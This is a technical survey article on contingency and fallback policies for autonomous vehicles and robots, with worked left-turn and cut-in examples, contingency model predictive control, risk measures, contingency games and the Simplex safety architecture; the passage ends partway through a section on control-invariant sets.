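# Contingency policies for autonomous agents facing unforeseen failures

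## Why an agent would carry a second policy

An autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car or a mobile robot, normally chooses its actions by a single rule, its primary policy, which engineers train or plan for the best performance they can get. A contingency policy is a second, complete rule that the agent keeps ready to take over if the primary policy stops being safe. It is one kind of fallback; others are simpler, such as a prepared emergency stop. Research on contingency policies comes mostly from robotics, automated driving and reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. Unforeseen failures are harder to prepare for than those engineers can describe beforehand.

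### A left turn across traffic

The test case in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) is a car turning left across a line of oncoming cars. The route is fixed, so the agent controls only the car's speed. It can speed up and cross ahead of the first oncoming car, or slow down and cross in the gap between two of them. Crossing first takes less time, so an agent trained to save time learns to do that.

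Now suppose that bad weather degrades the sensors, so the first car may be several metres closer than estimated. The fast crossing depended on that estimate and now risks a collision. The slow crossing happens after the first car has passed, so the same error matters much less. In simulation, a 50% larger collision radius around the first car made the fast crossing unsafe but left the slow one safe.

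The ego vehicle could take the slow option every time, but it would lose time on every ordinary turn. Taken to the extreme, such caution leads to what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Lecerf, 2022) describes this as a robot spending so long planning to avoid risks that it takes no action. With a second policy, the vehicle can drive fast by default and keep the slow crossing ready. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022) describes a contingency policy as one that gives up some performance to be safer than the best-performing policy.

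### The task as a decision process

Researchers usually write such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition model $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, can make distant rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

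In the left turn, the state consists of the ego vehicle's position and speed, and the positions and times to collision of the three nearest oncoming cars. The agent chooses one of six accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The reward is −0.1 per time step and −5 for a collision, so a collision carries the same penalty as fifty steps of delay.

A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its value from a state $s$ is the discounted reward that it can expect to collect from there:

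$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\big|\; s_0 = s\,\big].$$

The subscripts count time steps, and $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ gives for step $t$ when $\pi$ chooses the actions. The optimal policy, $\pi^*$, has the highest value. A real car never has the true state, only sensor readings. For example, it cannot observe whether an oncoming driver is aggressive or cooperative. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds an observation model $O$, which produces an observation $o_t$ from the state $s_t$, and the policy chooses actions from observations. A policy's trajectory, $\tau_\pi$, is the sequence of observations it produces over a run.

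The policy $\pi^*$ is optimal only for the $T$, $R$ and $O$ that its designers wrote down or simulated. If $T$ or $O$ changes, the ranking of the policies can reverse. Dietterich (2017) argues in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that an optimum often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. For example, the fast crossing is the quickest one that avoids a collision in the model, so it clears the first car by no more than the model requires, and a small error uses up the margin.

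### Randomness, ignorance and events outside the model

The outcome of the turn may be uncertain because the world itself is random, as with the throw of a die (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the agent lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). The agent can reduce epistemic uncertainty by gathering information, as a car does when it creeps into a junction to find out whether an oncoming driver will yield.

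The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller. Lecerf points out that someone who knew a die's speed, its spin and the friction of the table could in theory compute the result of the throw, and that a designer may treat another driver's intention either as random or as a hidden fact to discover. Specialists also classify similar cases differently. Lecerf and colleagues count imperfect sensors as a source of epistemic uncertainty, while Badings and colleagues (2023) count measurement noise as aleatoric. For an agent with a fallback, the practical question is whether it can resolve the uncertainty in time. If it can, gathering more information may be better than switching to the fallback.

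Both kinds of uncertainty can fit inside a model. A designer who does not know whether the oncoming driver will yield can still write down both possibilities. The driver's choice is a foreseen contingency because the designer knows its form at design time, though not whether or when it will happen. An unmodelled event is absent from both the model and the training environment. Dietterich uses the older terms "known unknowns" for foreseen contingencies and "unknown unknowns" for unmodelled events. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight made much the same distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the MDP tends to rule out Knight's uncertainty because it assumes that the world after training will be the same as the world in training.

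In a middle case, designers know the range a probability falls in but not its exact value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) illustrates this with two gambles. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process picks the actual probabilities afresh each round, so the agent can learn nothing from past rounds. The paper's agent maximises the worst case and therefore always takes the second gamble, but it still needs someone to supply the ranges.

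Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) formalise the fully unmodelled event in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. An agent's value function covers only the states the agent is aware of, so an action that looks good among those states can lead to one where $V$ is undefined. In their method, the agent gives the new state the average value of the known ones and learns from there. They prove that the total reward lost in learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This is a sensible way to explore, but it helps little at a junction, where there may be no second episode. The proof also assumes that unknown states are probably no better than the average known state, and it puts no comparable limit on how much worse they can be.

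Real events are not always easy to classify. In June 2022 a driverless Cruise robotaxi was turning left when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and a safety feature braked hard mid-turn. The other car went straight and hit the robotaxi near the rear. Any driver can imagine a car going straight from that lane, but the filing leaves open whether the software could represent this manoeuvre and judged it unlikely, or could not represent it at all.

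### Why no list of failures is complete

Adding every unmodelled event to an agent's model is a task that never ends. The computer scientist John McCarthy explained why in *Circumscription* (1980), using the example of a rule for when a rowboat will get a person across a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. More conditions follow, until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. In the same paper, a puzzle-solver objects that the boat might leak and, once that is ruled out, that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every condition the qualification problem.

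Dietterich makes the same point about starting a car, which requires fuel, battery power and no potato in the tail pipe. He also argues against aiming for a complete model, even if one were possible. A learned model's error rate rises roughly with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

Perhaps no list is needed, since one probability could cover "something else goes wrong". Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected Knight's distinction and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. McCarthy had already answered a version of this objection by pointing out that people usually never set up the sample space in which the sea monster would have a probability. That seems right as a description of how people plan, but the objection still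 has some merit, because even a rough catch-all probability can help designers judge whether a reserve is worth having, though not what it has to withstand.

McCarthy's solution was to let a program assume that the boat can be used unless the known facts imply otherwise, and to withdraw that assumption when a new fact contradicts it. A primary policy rests on a similar assumption. A contingency policy gives the agent something to do when the assumption fails, ideally whatever the cause.

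### When switching pays

The decision to switch does not require a diagnosis of what went wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that the primary policy fails if the agent stays with it, and $q$ the chance that the fallback fails if it takes over. Let $L$ be the loss from a failure, and $c$ the performance cost of the fallback, meaning the time or reward that the agent gives up by using it. Staying costs $pL$ on average and switching costs $qL + c$. Switching therefore pays when

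$$(p - q)\,L > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > q + \frac{c}{L}.$$

With the invented figures $L = 100$, $c = 2$ and $q = 0.01$, the break-even value of $p$ is $0.01 + 2/100 = 0.03$. In clear conditions the fast crossing might fail once in 200 turns, so $p = 0.005$. The expected loss is then 0.5 from staying and 3 from switching. If a blurred position estimate raises $p$ to 0.2, the expected loss from staying rises to 20, while the expected loss from switching remains 3.

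The break-even value depends heavily on $L$ and drops to 0.012 at $L = 1{,}000$. In the simulated junction, where the penalty is 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each time step, a crossing that took five steps longer would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a collision by more than ten percentage points. Few passengers would accept that trade-off, so a reward that works well for training is not necessarily the right scale for deciding when to switch.

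The value of $q$ matters just as much, and it has to describe the fallback under the same changed conditions that raised $p$. If the fault that blurs the first car also blurs the others, $q$ may rise with $p$. At $p = q = 0.2$, the agent gains nothing by switching and still loses $c$.

Sometimes designers know only that $p$ lies between 0.005 and 0.2. An agent that guards against the worst case then compares 20 with 3 and takes the slow crossing. It also takes the slow crossing on every clear day when $p$ is really 0.005, which is a milder form of the freezing robot's behavior.

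### What it costs to keep the option open

The agent incurs $c$ only when it switches. It may also lose something on every run, even when nothing goes wrong, because a fallback is useful only while the agent can still reach it. In the simulated junction, the ego vehicle starts at 20 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² at most, so it needs 50 metres to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it uses 44 metres of road and reaches 24 m/s, at which speed it needs 72 metres to stop. Past some point it can no longer drop back into the gap. To keep the slow crossing available, it has to delay accelerating until it has a reliable estimate of the first car's position, and it loses that time on every turn.

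Call this standing cost $k$, and let $e$ be the share of runs in which trouble arises. In a troubled run the fallback saves $(p - q)L - c$, which is 17 with the figures above. Keeping the option open is worthwhile when

$$e\,[(p - q)\,L - c] > k.$$

With $k = 0.05$, a second policy is worth carrying only if trouble occurs more often than once in 340 runs. The table gives the average loss per run above and below that rate, on the generous assumption that the agent switches policies in every troubled run and no others.

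| Way of crossing | Trouble in 1 run of 100 | Trouble in 1 run of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast, no fallback | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Always slow | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fast, with the slow crossing kept open | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Cruise reported one collision of the kind described above in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. But if $e$ were near that figure, with the other numbers unchanged, $k$, the standing loss from keeping a reserve, would have to be below about 0.00014 per turn, on a scale where a collision is a loss of 100. Hardly any reserve would be worth keeping for that event alone. A general fallback does better in this calculation than a specific one, because its $e$ includes every kind of trouble it can handle, even kinds nobody has listed. There is no record from which to estimate how much the unlisted kinds add, so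 the case for a fallback is most secure when $k$ is small enough that a rough guess at $e$ will do.

*SafetyNet* (2021) measures the trade-off of adding a fallback layer to a machine-learned driving planner. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95%, but it also made the car drive more conservatively, which increased passive behaviour by 29.5%. The two percentages can't be compared directly, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a collision is compared with a hesitation.

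### Where the approaches part

Researchers disagree about what an agent should hold in reserve. Some plan a separate branch of actions, called a contingency plan, for each event they foresee. Others give the agent a checked route to a safe state, usually a stop, that it can follow without knowing what went wrong. Lecerf and colleagues train a second policy that reaches the same goal in a different way. The idea predates their work. Dietterich quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as saying that people usually know several ways to do something, so they have another when one fails.

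Some researchers store no fallback and rely instead on one very robust policy or on a plan made at run time. Lehman and colleagues call the usual way of building a single robust policy "anticipate-and-train", and they contrast it with evolution, which maintains many different lineages and lets events eliminate the ones that fail. The contrast supports variety, but it is a weaker guide to method because evolution tests lineages by letting most of them die out.

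The disagreement is about three questions. The first is when to switch, which depends on what test, or trigger, should pass control to the fallback and whether the fallback can still succeed from the hand-off state. The second is whether the fallback still works after whatever broke the primary policy, so that $q$ stays low when $p$ is high. The third is how to measure the benefit of a fallback against failures that, by definition, nobody knew to test for.

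## Planning a branch for each foreseen contingency

The most direct way to prepare for trouble is to name the events that could cause it and plan a response to each. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "contingency" for these foreseen events, such as a failed actuator, a vehicle that emerges from behind an obstruction or a driver who merges aggressively. People who plan this way assume that most dangerous events are of a known kind. If they are right, the agent can prepare a plan for each event, and it should remain able to carry out any of those plans until it learns which one it needs.

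There is a strong case for preparing in advance, because some responses can't be started late. Bresina, Dearden and colleagues (2002), in *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, give the example of a spacecraft's backup system that has to warm up before it can take over. If the main system fails during a landing, there is no time to warm up the backup, however fast the computer can replan.

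### Conditional planners

The designers of early planning programs assumed that the agent fully knows the starting conditions, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that the world changes only when the agent changes it. A program built on those assumptions cannot produce even a plan such as "take Western Avenue, or Ashland if Western is blocked". *Planning for Contingencies* (Pryor and Collins, 1996) describes Cassandra, a planner that can produce plans of this kind.

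Cassandra represents an action by its preconditions and effects. An uncertain effect has an extra precondition that the planner can neither observe nor influence. For example, a faulty drinks machine delivers a can under one unknown condition and fails to deliver one under another. Each source of uncertainty has a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and a contingency combines one outcome from each source.

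Cassandra then labels every step with the contingencies in which the agent must perform it and those in which it must not. Suppose the goal is to have a coin lying heads up, and the first step is to toss it. The agent should turn the coin over if it lands tails up, but Cassandra rules that step out if it lands heads up, because turning it over would ruin the result. At a decision step, the agent chooses which branch to follow. Cassandra treats getting the information needed for that choice as a further goal and plans for it.

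The finished plan reaches its goal in every contingency on the list. Pryor and Collins acknowledge that Cassandra does not use probabilities or assess whether an outcome is worth planning for, and that it was too slow for practical use. It also leaves out events that the agent's own actions do not cause, unless the designer can describe them as unknown starting conditions. This is a serious gap for driving, where most of the danger comes from what other people do.

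### Choosing which contingencies to plan for

A complete list of contingencies soon becomes unmanageable. A daily plan for a Mars rover contains about a hundred actions. If each action could only succeed or fail, there would be $2^{100}$ contingencies, or about $10^{30}$. In practice the uncertainty is mostly about continuous quantities, such as how long a drive takes and how much power it uses.

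Bresina and colleagues work through a very small case in which a rover approaches a target, digs, backs away and takes spectral images worth 100 points. It can instead take a high-resolution photograph worth 10 points, or switch to a panorama and look for other rocks. Solving even this case exactly required about 2.7 million states, and the number grows exponentially with the number of actions.

Planning for the worst case avoids this calculation, but it wastes opportunities. In the example, a cautious rover always takes the photograph and scores 10, while the ambitious plan scores 32 on average. Relying entirely on replanning is also a problem, because the rover's computer is weak, staff on Earth must approve risky actions in advance, and they can typically send commands only once a day. The paper quotes an estimate that the 1997 Pathfinder rover spent between 40% and 75% of its time idle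 because its plans had failed.

Just-In-Case scheduling is a compromise that adds branches only where a schedule is most likely to break. Drummond, Bresina and Swanson developed it for telescopes, and Bresina and colleagues discuss how to extend it to rovers. The planner first builds a schedule from the expected duration of each activity, then uses statistical simulation to find where to add branches. Operators can still read and check the plan, and replanning covers the remaining contingencies.

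The weakness is that the most likely point of failure may be a poor place for a branch. A rover that runs short of power at the last step has no power left for an alternative. In the small example, the best place for the branch depended on the starting time. With an early start, it was best to begin the primary plan and decide later, based on how much time remained. With a start between about 13:40 and 13:48, it was best to abandon the primary plan at once. A frequent failure therefore justifies a branch only if the agent can still achieve something by switching plans, and the same condition determines whether any fallback is worth keeping.

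### Contingency model predictive control

Planners for vehicles look only a few seconds ahead, but they have to finish in a fraction of a second. Many use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Contingency MPC plans a tree of trajectories instead of the single trajectory used in ordinary MPC.

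The planner begins with a scenario tree, in which each branch $b$ is one way events may unfold over the next $N$ time steps. It applies safety constraints to every branch and gives each a weight $w_b$, usually a probability from a model of how other drivers behave. It also requires any two branches $b$ and $b'$ to use the same actions until $\tau(b,b')$, the first time at which the agent can tell them apart. Without this rule, called non-anticipativity, the planner could find an ideal response to each future, but the agent would have no basis for choosing which one to begin.

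In the notation used earlier for states and actions, the problem that Zheng and colleagues set out is

$$\min_{a}\;\sum_b w_b\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\ell(s_t^b,a_t^b)+\ell_N(s_N^b)\Big]$$

subject to

$$s_0^b=s_0,\qquad s_{t+1}^b=f_t^b(s_t^b,a_t^b),\qquad s_t^b\in\mathcal{S}_t^b,\qquad a_t^b=a_t^{b'}\ \text{ for } t<\tau(b,b').$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, such as lost time or discomfort, and $\ell_N$ is the cost of the final state. The function $f_t^b$ describes how the vehicle moves on branch $b$, and $\mathcal{S}_t^b$ is the set of safe states on that branch. The weights appear only in the cost, so the safety constraint is just as strict on a branch with weight 0.001 as on one with weight 0.9.

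### A car that may cut in

In this example, which uses invented figures, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car 30 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s. The car may cut in, but the ego vehicle will need two seconds to find out. The planner assumes the ego vehicle can brake at up to 4 m/s² and tries to keep it at least 4 metres behind the other car if that car cuts in. Plans are judged by how much distance the ego vehicle loses over ten seconds, compared with holding its speed.

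If the ego vehicle holds 30 m/s, the gap shrinks to 10 metres in two seconds. If the other car then cut in, the ego vehicle would need 12.5 metres to match its speed, so the two would collide.

A single sequence of actions that is safe in both futures avoids the collision, but it slows the ego vehicle even when the other car never leaves its lane. The ego vehicle would gain 100 metres on the other car if it held its speed for ten seconds. To stay 4 metres behind, it can gain only 26 metres, so it loses 74 metres of progress.

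With a branching plan, the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² for the first two seconds. It is then travelling at 28 m/s with a gap of 12 metres. If the other car cuts in, the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and matches its speed after closing another 8 metres, which leaves exactly 4 metres. If the other car stays in its lane, the ego vehicle accelerates back to 30 m/s at 1 m/s².

| Plan | Loss if the other car stays in its lane | Loss if it cuts in |
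|---|---|---|
| Hold 30 m/s | 0 m | Collision |
| One sequence for both futures | 74 m | 74 m |
| Brake gently, then branch | 4 m | 74 m |

If the chance of a cut-in is 0.1, the branching plan loses 11 metres on average. It loses 4 metres, or about 0.13 seconds of driving, even when no cut-in occurs, because the vehicle slows down in case one does. Any gentler steady braking would violate the safety constraint on the cut-in branch, so the first two seconds of the plan stay the same even if the estimated chance falls to 0.001. Learning the other driver's intention earlier would help more. If it became clear after one second, the ego vehicle could hold 30 m/s until then and still keep a gap of 7.5 metres. For this reason, some planners choose the branching time online instead of fixing it in advance.

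Zheng and colleagues divide the field into reactive and proactive methods. Reactive methods wait until the agent has observed or reliably inferred the event, then trigger a fallback or restrict what the primary policy may do. Proactive methods keep several responses open while the outcome is still uncertain. In the example, a purely reactive car holds its speed and recognises the cut-in after two seconds, when it can no longer avoid a collision.

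According to one review, engineers mostly respond to internal faults, such as a dead sensor, after they occur, but increasingly plan ahead for what other road users might do. This division makes sense because a fault is often abrupt and the vehicle must be stabilised immediately, while another driver's intention emerges gradually. The two methods also combine well, for example when a planner requires every branch to end in a verified safe state.

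### Loss of grip on a real car

Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, tested a two-branch version on an automated Volkswagen GTI. One branch follows the desired path on snow, with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The other assumes ice, with a coefficient of 0.10, and has to keep the car stable and on the road. The branches share only the first steering command. The controller carries out that command and then plans both branches again, so it never formally chooses between them.

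Alsterda and colleagues assign no probability to the ice branch. They argue that the friction along a road may not have a well-defined distribution, and that engineers may not feel comfortable assigning one to a child's behaviour. Their controller requires only a feasible escape, which need not be smooth or comfortable.

The car first took a left turn on snow at 5 m/s. The ordinary controller followed the centre of the lane closely. The contingency controller went wide and steered early, which made the curve gentler. There was no ice, so the detour was unnecessary. The researchers then repeated the turn onto polished ice. With the ordinary controller, the car went out of control, crossed the road boundary and recovered only after it had slid onto snow. With the contingency controller, the car drifted 20 cm past the edge of the road.

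Planning the second branch raised the average computing time from 4.5 to 11 milliseconds. The experiment demonstrates the method on real ice, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated runs. The controller could only steer, and the researchers acknowledge that slowing down may have been the simplest solution. They also found that their simplified tyre model sometimes predicted more grip than the ice could provide, so the contingency plan was slightly wrong. Alsterda and Gerdes later tested the approach on a full-size car with an obstacle that suddenly appears in its path, in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021).

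### Learning how other drivers react

Unlike ice, other drivers respond to what the car does. In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021) call it active contingency planning when the agent's own movement, such as creeping into a junction, helps reveal which branch it is on.

Their planner learns a model of all the vehicles together from recorded trajectories. At each step, the model generates each vehicle's next position from the past positions of all the vehicles and a random number for that vehicle. To plan, the agent fixes its own random numbers and leaves those of the other drivers free. The same fixed numbers produce different movements depending on what the other drivers do. The plan is therefore a policy that reacts at every step, and nobody has to specify when to branch.

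The researchers tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on left turns, right turns and overtaking, where the other driver might or might not cooperate. They trained it on one location per manoeuvre and tested it on three others, with ten runs at each. The table shows the number of runs, out of 30, in which the vehicle reached its goal as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
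|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planner | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| One fixed path for the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans the other driver's moves as well as its own | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Ignores other drivers' behaviour | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The fixed-path planner reached its goal in all 90 runs, but it waited for the other car every time. The planner that chose both drivers' moves relied on the other driver cooperating and came close to a collision whenever that driver didn't.

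This is good evidence that contingent plans can be both quick and safe when the possible events are known. The test provides little evidence about other events, because Rhinehart and colleagues generated the training data with hand-written policies designed to produce each outcome, then tested on different streets with the same behaviours.

### When the branch weights are wrong

The weights come from a predictor and may be inaccurate, which *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) identifies as a significant challenge. In the cut-in example, a wrong weight did no harm because the safety constraint was absolute. Many working planners use softer constraints. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) penalize constraint violations and multiply the penalty by the branch's weight, so a branch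 whose weight is too low gets less protection.

Their remedy is to replace the average cost with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $J_b$ is the total cost of branch $b$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\max_{v}\sum_b v_b J_b,\qquad 0\le v_b\le \frac{w_b}{\alpha},\qquad \sum_b v_b=1.$$

In effect, the planner guards against the worst case in which the predictor has understated any branch's probability by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. In the cut-in example, $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary average cost of 11 metres. At $\alpha=0.2$, the weight of the cut-in can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the cost becomes 39 metres. At $\alpha=0.1$, the cut-in receives all the weight.

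Chen and colleagues simulated an ego vehicle trying to overtake a car that might change lanes and block it. With $\alpha=0.9$, the ego vehicle nudged forward, which lowered the predicted chance of a lane change, and then overtook. With $\alpha=0.1$, it stayed behind, much like a controller that avoids every possible movement of the other car. The nudge works because drivers in the prediction model tend to avoid unsafe manoeuvres. If an actual driver doesn't, nudging forward puts the ego vehicle in a worse position.

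Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MARC*, measured the contribution of each component in a simulated cut-in, with 100 runs per planner.

| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average hardest braking | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 83% | 3.48 m/s² | 1.37 m |
| Fixed branching time | 93% | 2.52 m/s² | 2.53 m |
| Adaptive branching time | 96% | 1.63 m/s² | 3.45 m |
| Adaptive branching time and CVaR | 100% | 1.14 m/s² | 4.12 m |

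Branching accounted for most of the safety gain, and the risk measure added a little more. A hundred runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The other car cut in on every run, so the table shows the benefit when the foreseen event happens but not the downside when it doesn't.

Li and colleagues tested false alarms separately by adding noise that made the predictor overestimate the chance of a lane change while the other car stayed in its lane. Their planner finished in 7.6 seconds, compared with 8.7 for EPSILON, an earlier planner that prepares a trajectory for only one selected scenario. A missed alarm, where the predictor gives almost no weight to a cut-in that then happens, would be a harder and more important test.

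### Contingency games

A prediction of what another person will do may also be wrong because that person is reacting to the agent. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to account for this reaction. In its main example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may be heading for either side of the road. The car plans one trajectory for each intention and weights it by the current estimated probability of that intention. The method also calculates the path that a self-interested pedestrian with each intention would choose in response to the car. A solution is an equilibrium, in which neither the car nor either version of the pedestrian could do better by changing only its own path.

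The car's trajectories must use the same actions until a branching time, the assumed moment when the pedestrian's intention becomes clear. If the branching time is immediate, the car has a separate plan for each intention but still has to guess which to follow, and if both intentions are equally likely, it is on a collision course half the time. If the branching time is beyond the planning horizon, the car needs one plan for both intentions and brakes hard, because either side of the road might be blocked. Contingency games handle branching times between these extremes.

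The method makes three simplifying assumptions: the list of possible intentions is finite, the pedestrian acts rationally on one of them, and the car's uncertainty about which one disappears all at once. Peters and colleagues relax the last assumption by updating the belief each time the car replans. The model still doesn't cover a pedestrian who is distracted or who changes their mind after the branching time.

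### Results from 2025 and 2026

Contingency planners usually look only a few seconds ahead, so a car might avoid every collision and still miss its exit. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) adds a layer that tracks long-term goals. Engineers state those goals in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always avoid this" and "eventually reach that". This upper layer rules out moves that would make the goals unattainable, and the lower layer chooses among the rest by solving a contingency game for the current situation.

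Schweppe and Schmuck tested the system in a driving simulation and on physical robots, and report that their new solver is faster than existing ones and scales better. The agent is guaranteed to reach its goals only under certain assumptions. In their robot example, the other robot must leave a region when asked under agreed conditions. They state this assumption explicitly in the specification, so an engineer at least knows what to monitor.

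Other recent progress has mainly been in speed and in handling hidden road users. According to Zheng and colleagues, planners published in 2026 split the tree into smaller problems that can be solved in parallel. They handle dense traffic with blocked views in tens of milliseconds, in simulation and on vehicle hardware. Another 2026 method calculates everywhere a hidden road user could reach and keeps a braking plan available, without driving as if someone were always there. CoPlanner, also from 2026, uses a generative model to produce a shared first segment and several continuations, but it weights all scenarios equally and cannot guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step.

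### Events outside the tree

These guarantees cover only the futures in the tree. Suppose the car in the worked example cuts in and then brakes at 4 m/s², with the ego vehicle 12 metres behind and closing at 8 m/s. If the ego vehicle also brakes at 4 m/s², the closing speed stays the same and the cars collide after 1.5 seconds. An engineer could add a branch for this, but as with McCarthy's rowboat, there is always another condition to add. CVaR doesn't protect against such events either, because an event without a branch has a weight of zero, which stays zero when divided by $\alpha$.

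The computation needed grows quickly as branches are added. With $m$ possible behaviours for each of $n$ other cars and $d$ rounds of branching, the tree has $m^{nd}$ futures. Chen and colleagues used three behaviours, one other car and two rounds, which gives nine futures, and their planner took up to 100 milliseconds. Three other cars would give 729 futures, and five would give 59,049. Planners therefore prune the tree, for example by considering only the cars that seem most relevant. Zheng and colleagues warn that pruning may discard a critical scenario, and that faster solvers allow larger trees but the number of futures still grows exponentially.

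Defenders of the approach reply that the tree need not be complete, because the planner keeps rebuilding it. Li and colleagues' planner runs 20 times a second, so an unexpected state soon becomes the starting point of a new tree. This reply is sound when the vehicle still has some physical reserve. In the example, if the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² the planner assumed, the ego vehicle can respond to the sudden braking and keep a 4-metre gap. But replanning cannot restore room that the vehicle has already used up, as the ordinary controller's slide on the ice showed.

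Engineers can also make a short list of contingencies cover more events by describing each event by its effect. Alsterda and colleagues planned a branch for a friction coefficient of 0.10, which would work equally well if oil or wet leaves caused the loss of grip, even if nobody had thought of those causes. This is probably the best way to make foreseen branches useful against unforeseen causes, but it works only when the effect is close to one in the tree. It also fails when the fault affects something all the branches share. Every branch starts from the same estimate of the present state, $s_0$, so a sensor error that shifts this estimate by several metres makes all of them wrong.

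## Keeping a checked route to a safe state

Other engineers start from the safe state instead of building a scenario tree. They allow the vehicle to take only actions that leave it a route to a state where it can remain without harm, and its software checks for such a route many times a second. A driver who always keeps enough clear road to stop in doesn't have to guess whether the next obstacle will be a fallen tree or a stalled lorry, because stopping works for both.

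To build such a system, engineers need to know certain limits: how hard the vehicle can brake, how far its sensors can detect objects and how fast other road users can move. They do not need to describe specific events in advance. If an unforeseen event stays within those limits, the route still works. The route also protects against faults in the primary policy, since a checker can test any proposed action without knowing how the policy produced it. This is very useful when the primary policy is a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

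### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which places a simple, trusted controller behind a complex one, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In a doctoral dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, is correct, but they cannot prove this for a faster one. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which prevents the program from changing, adding or deleting items. The component then checks that the list is in order, which takes much less work than sorting it. If the fast program gets the order wrong or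 misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

It may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command to a physical system is correct, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. It rejects the command if that state might be outside the stability margin, and otherwise accepts it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

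Sha lists three things for engineers to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller runs on time, and it works despite every fault in the assumed fault model. The last condition means that Simplex still needs a list of possible faults in the hardware and sensors that both controllers rely on. This list is shorter because it does not have to include the mistakes that the complex software might make.

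### Control-invariant sets and safety filters

A state can be free of any collision and still be hopeless. A car travelling at 20 m/s five metres from a wall has not hit anything, but no action will save it. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the agent can always stay safe. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ be the states in which no failure has happened. A set $\mathcal{C}\subseteq\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ is control-invariant if

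$$\text{for every } s\in\mathcal{C} \text{ there is an action } a\in A \text{ such that } f(s,a)\in\mathcal{C}.$$

An agent in $\mathcal{C}$ always has at least one action that keeps it there, so it can remain safe indefinitely.

For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle, the set is easy to write down. If the obstacle is $d$ metres away, the speed is $v$ and the brakes can deliver a deceleration of $b$, the car's margin is

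$$h(s)=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the states where $h(s)\ge 0$. At 20 m/s and 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 metres, as in the left turn. Full braking uses up distance exactly as fast as it shortens the stopping distance, so the margin stays the same until the car stands still.

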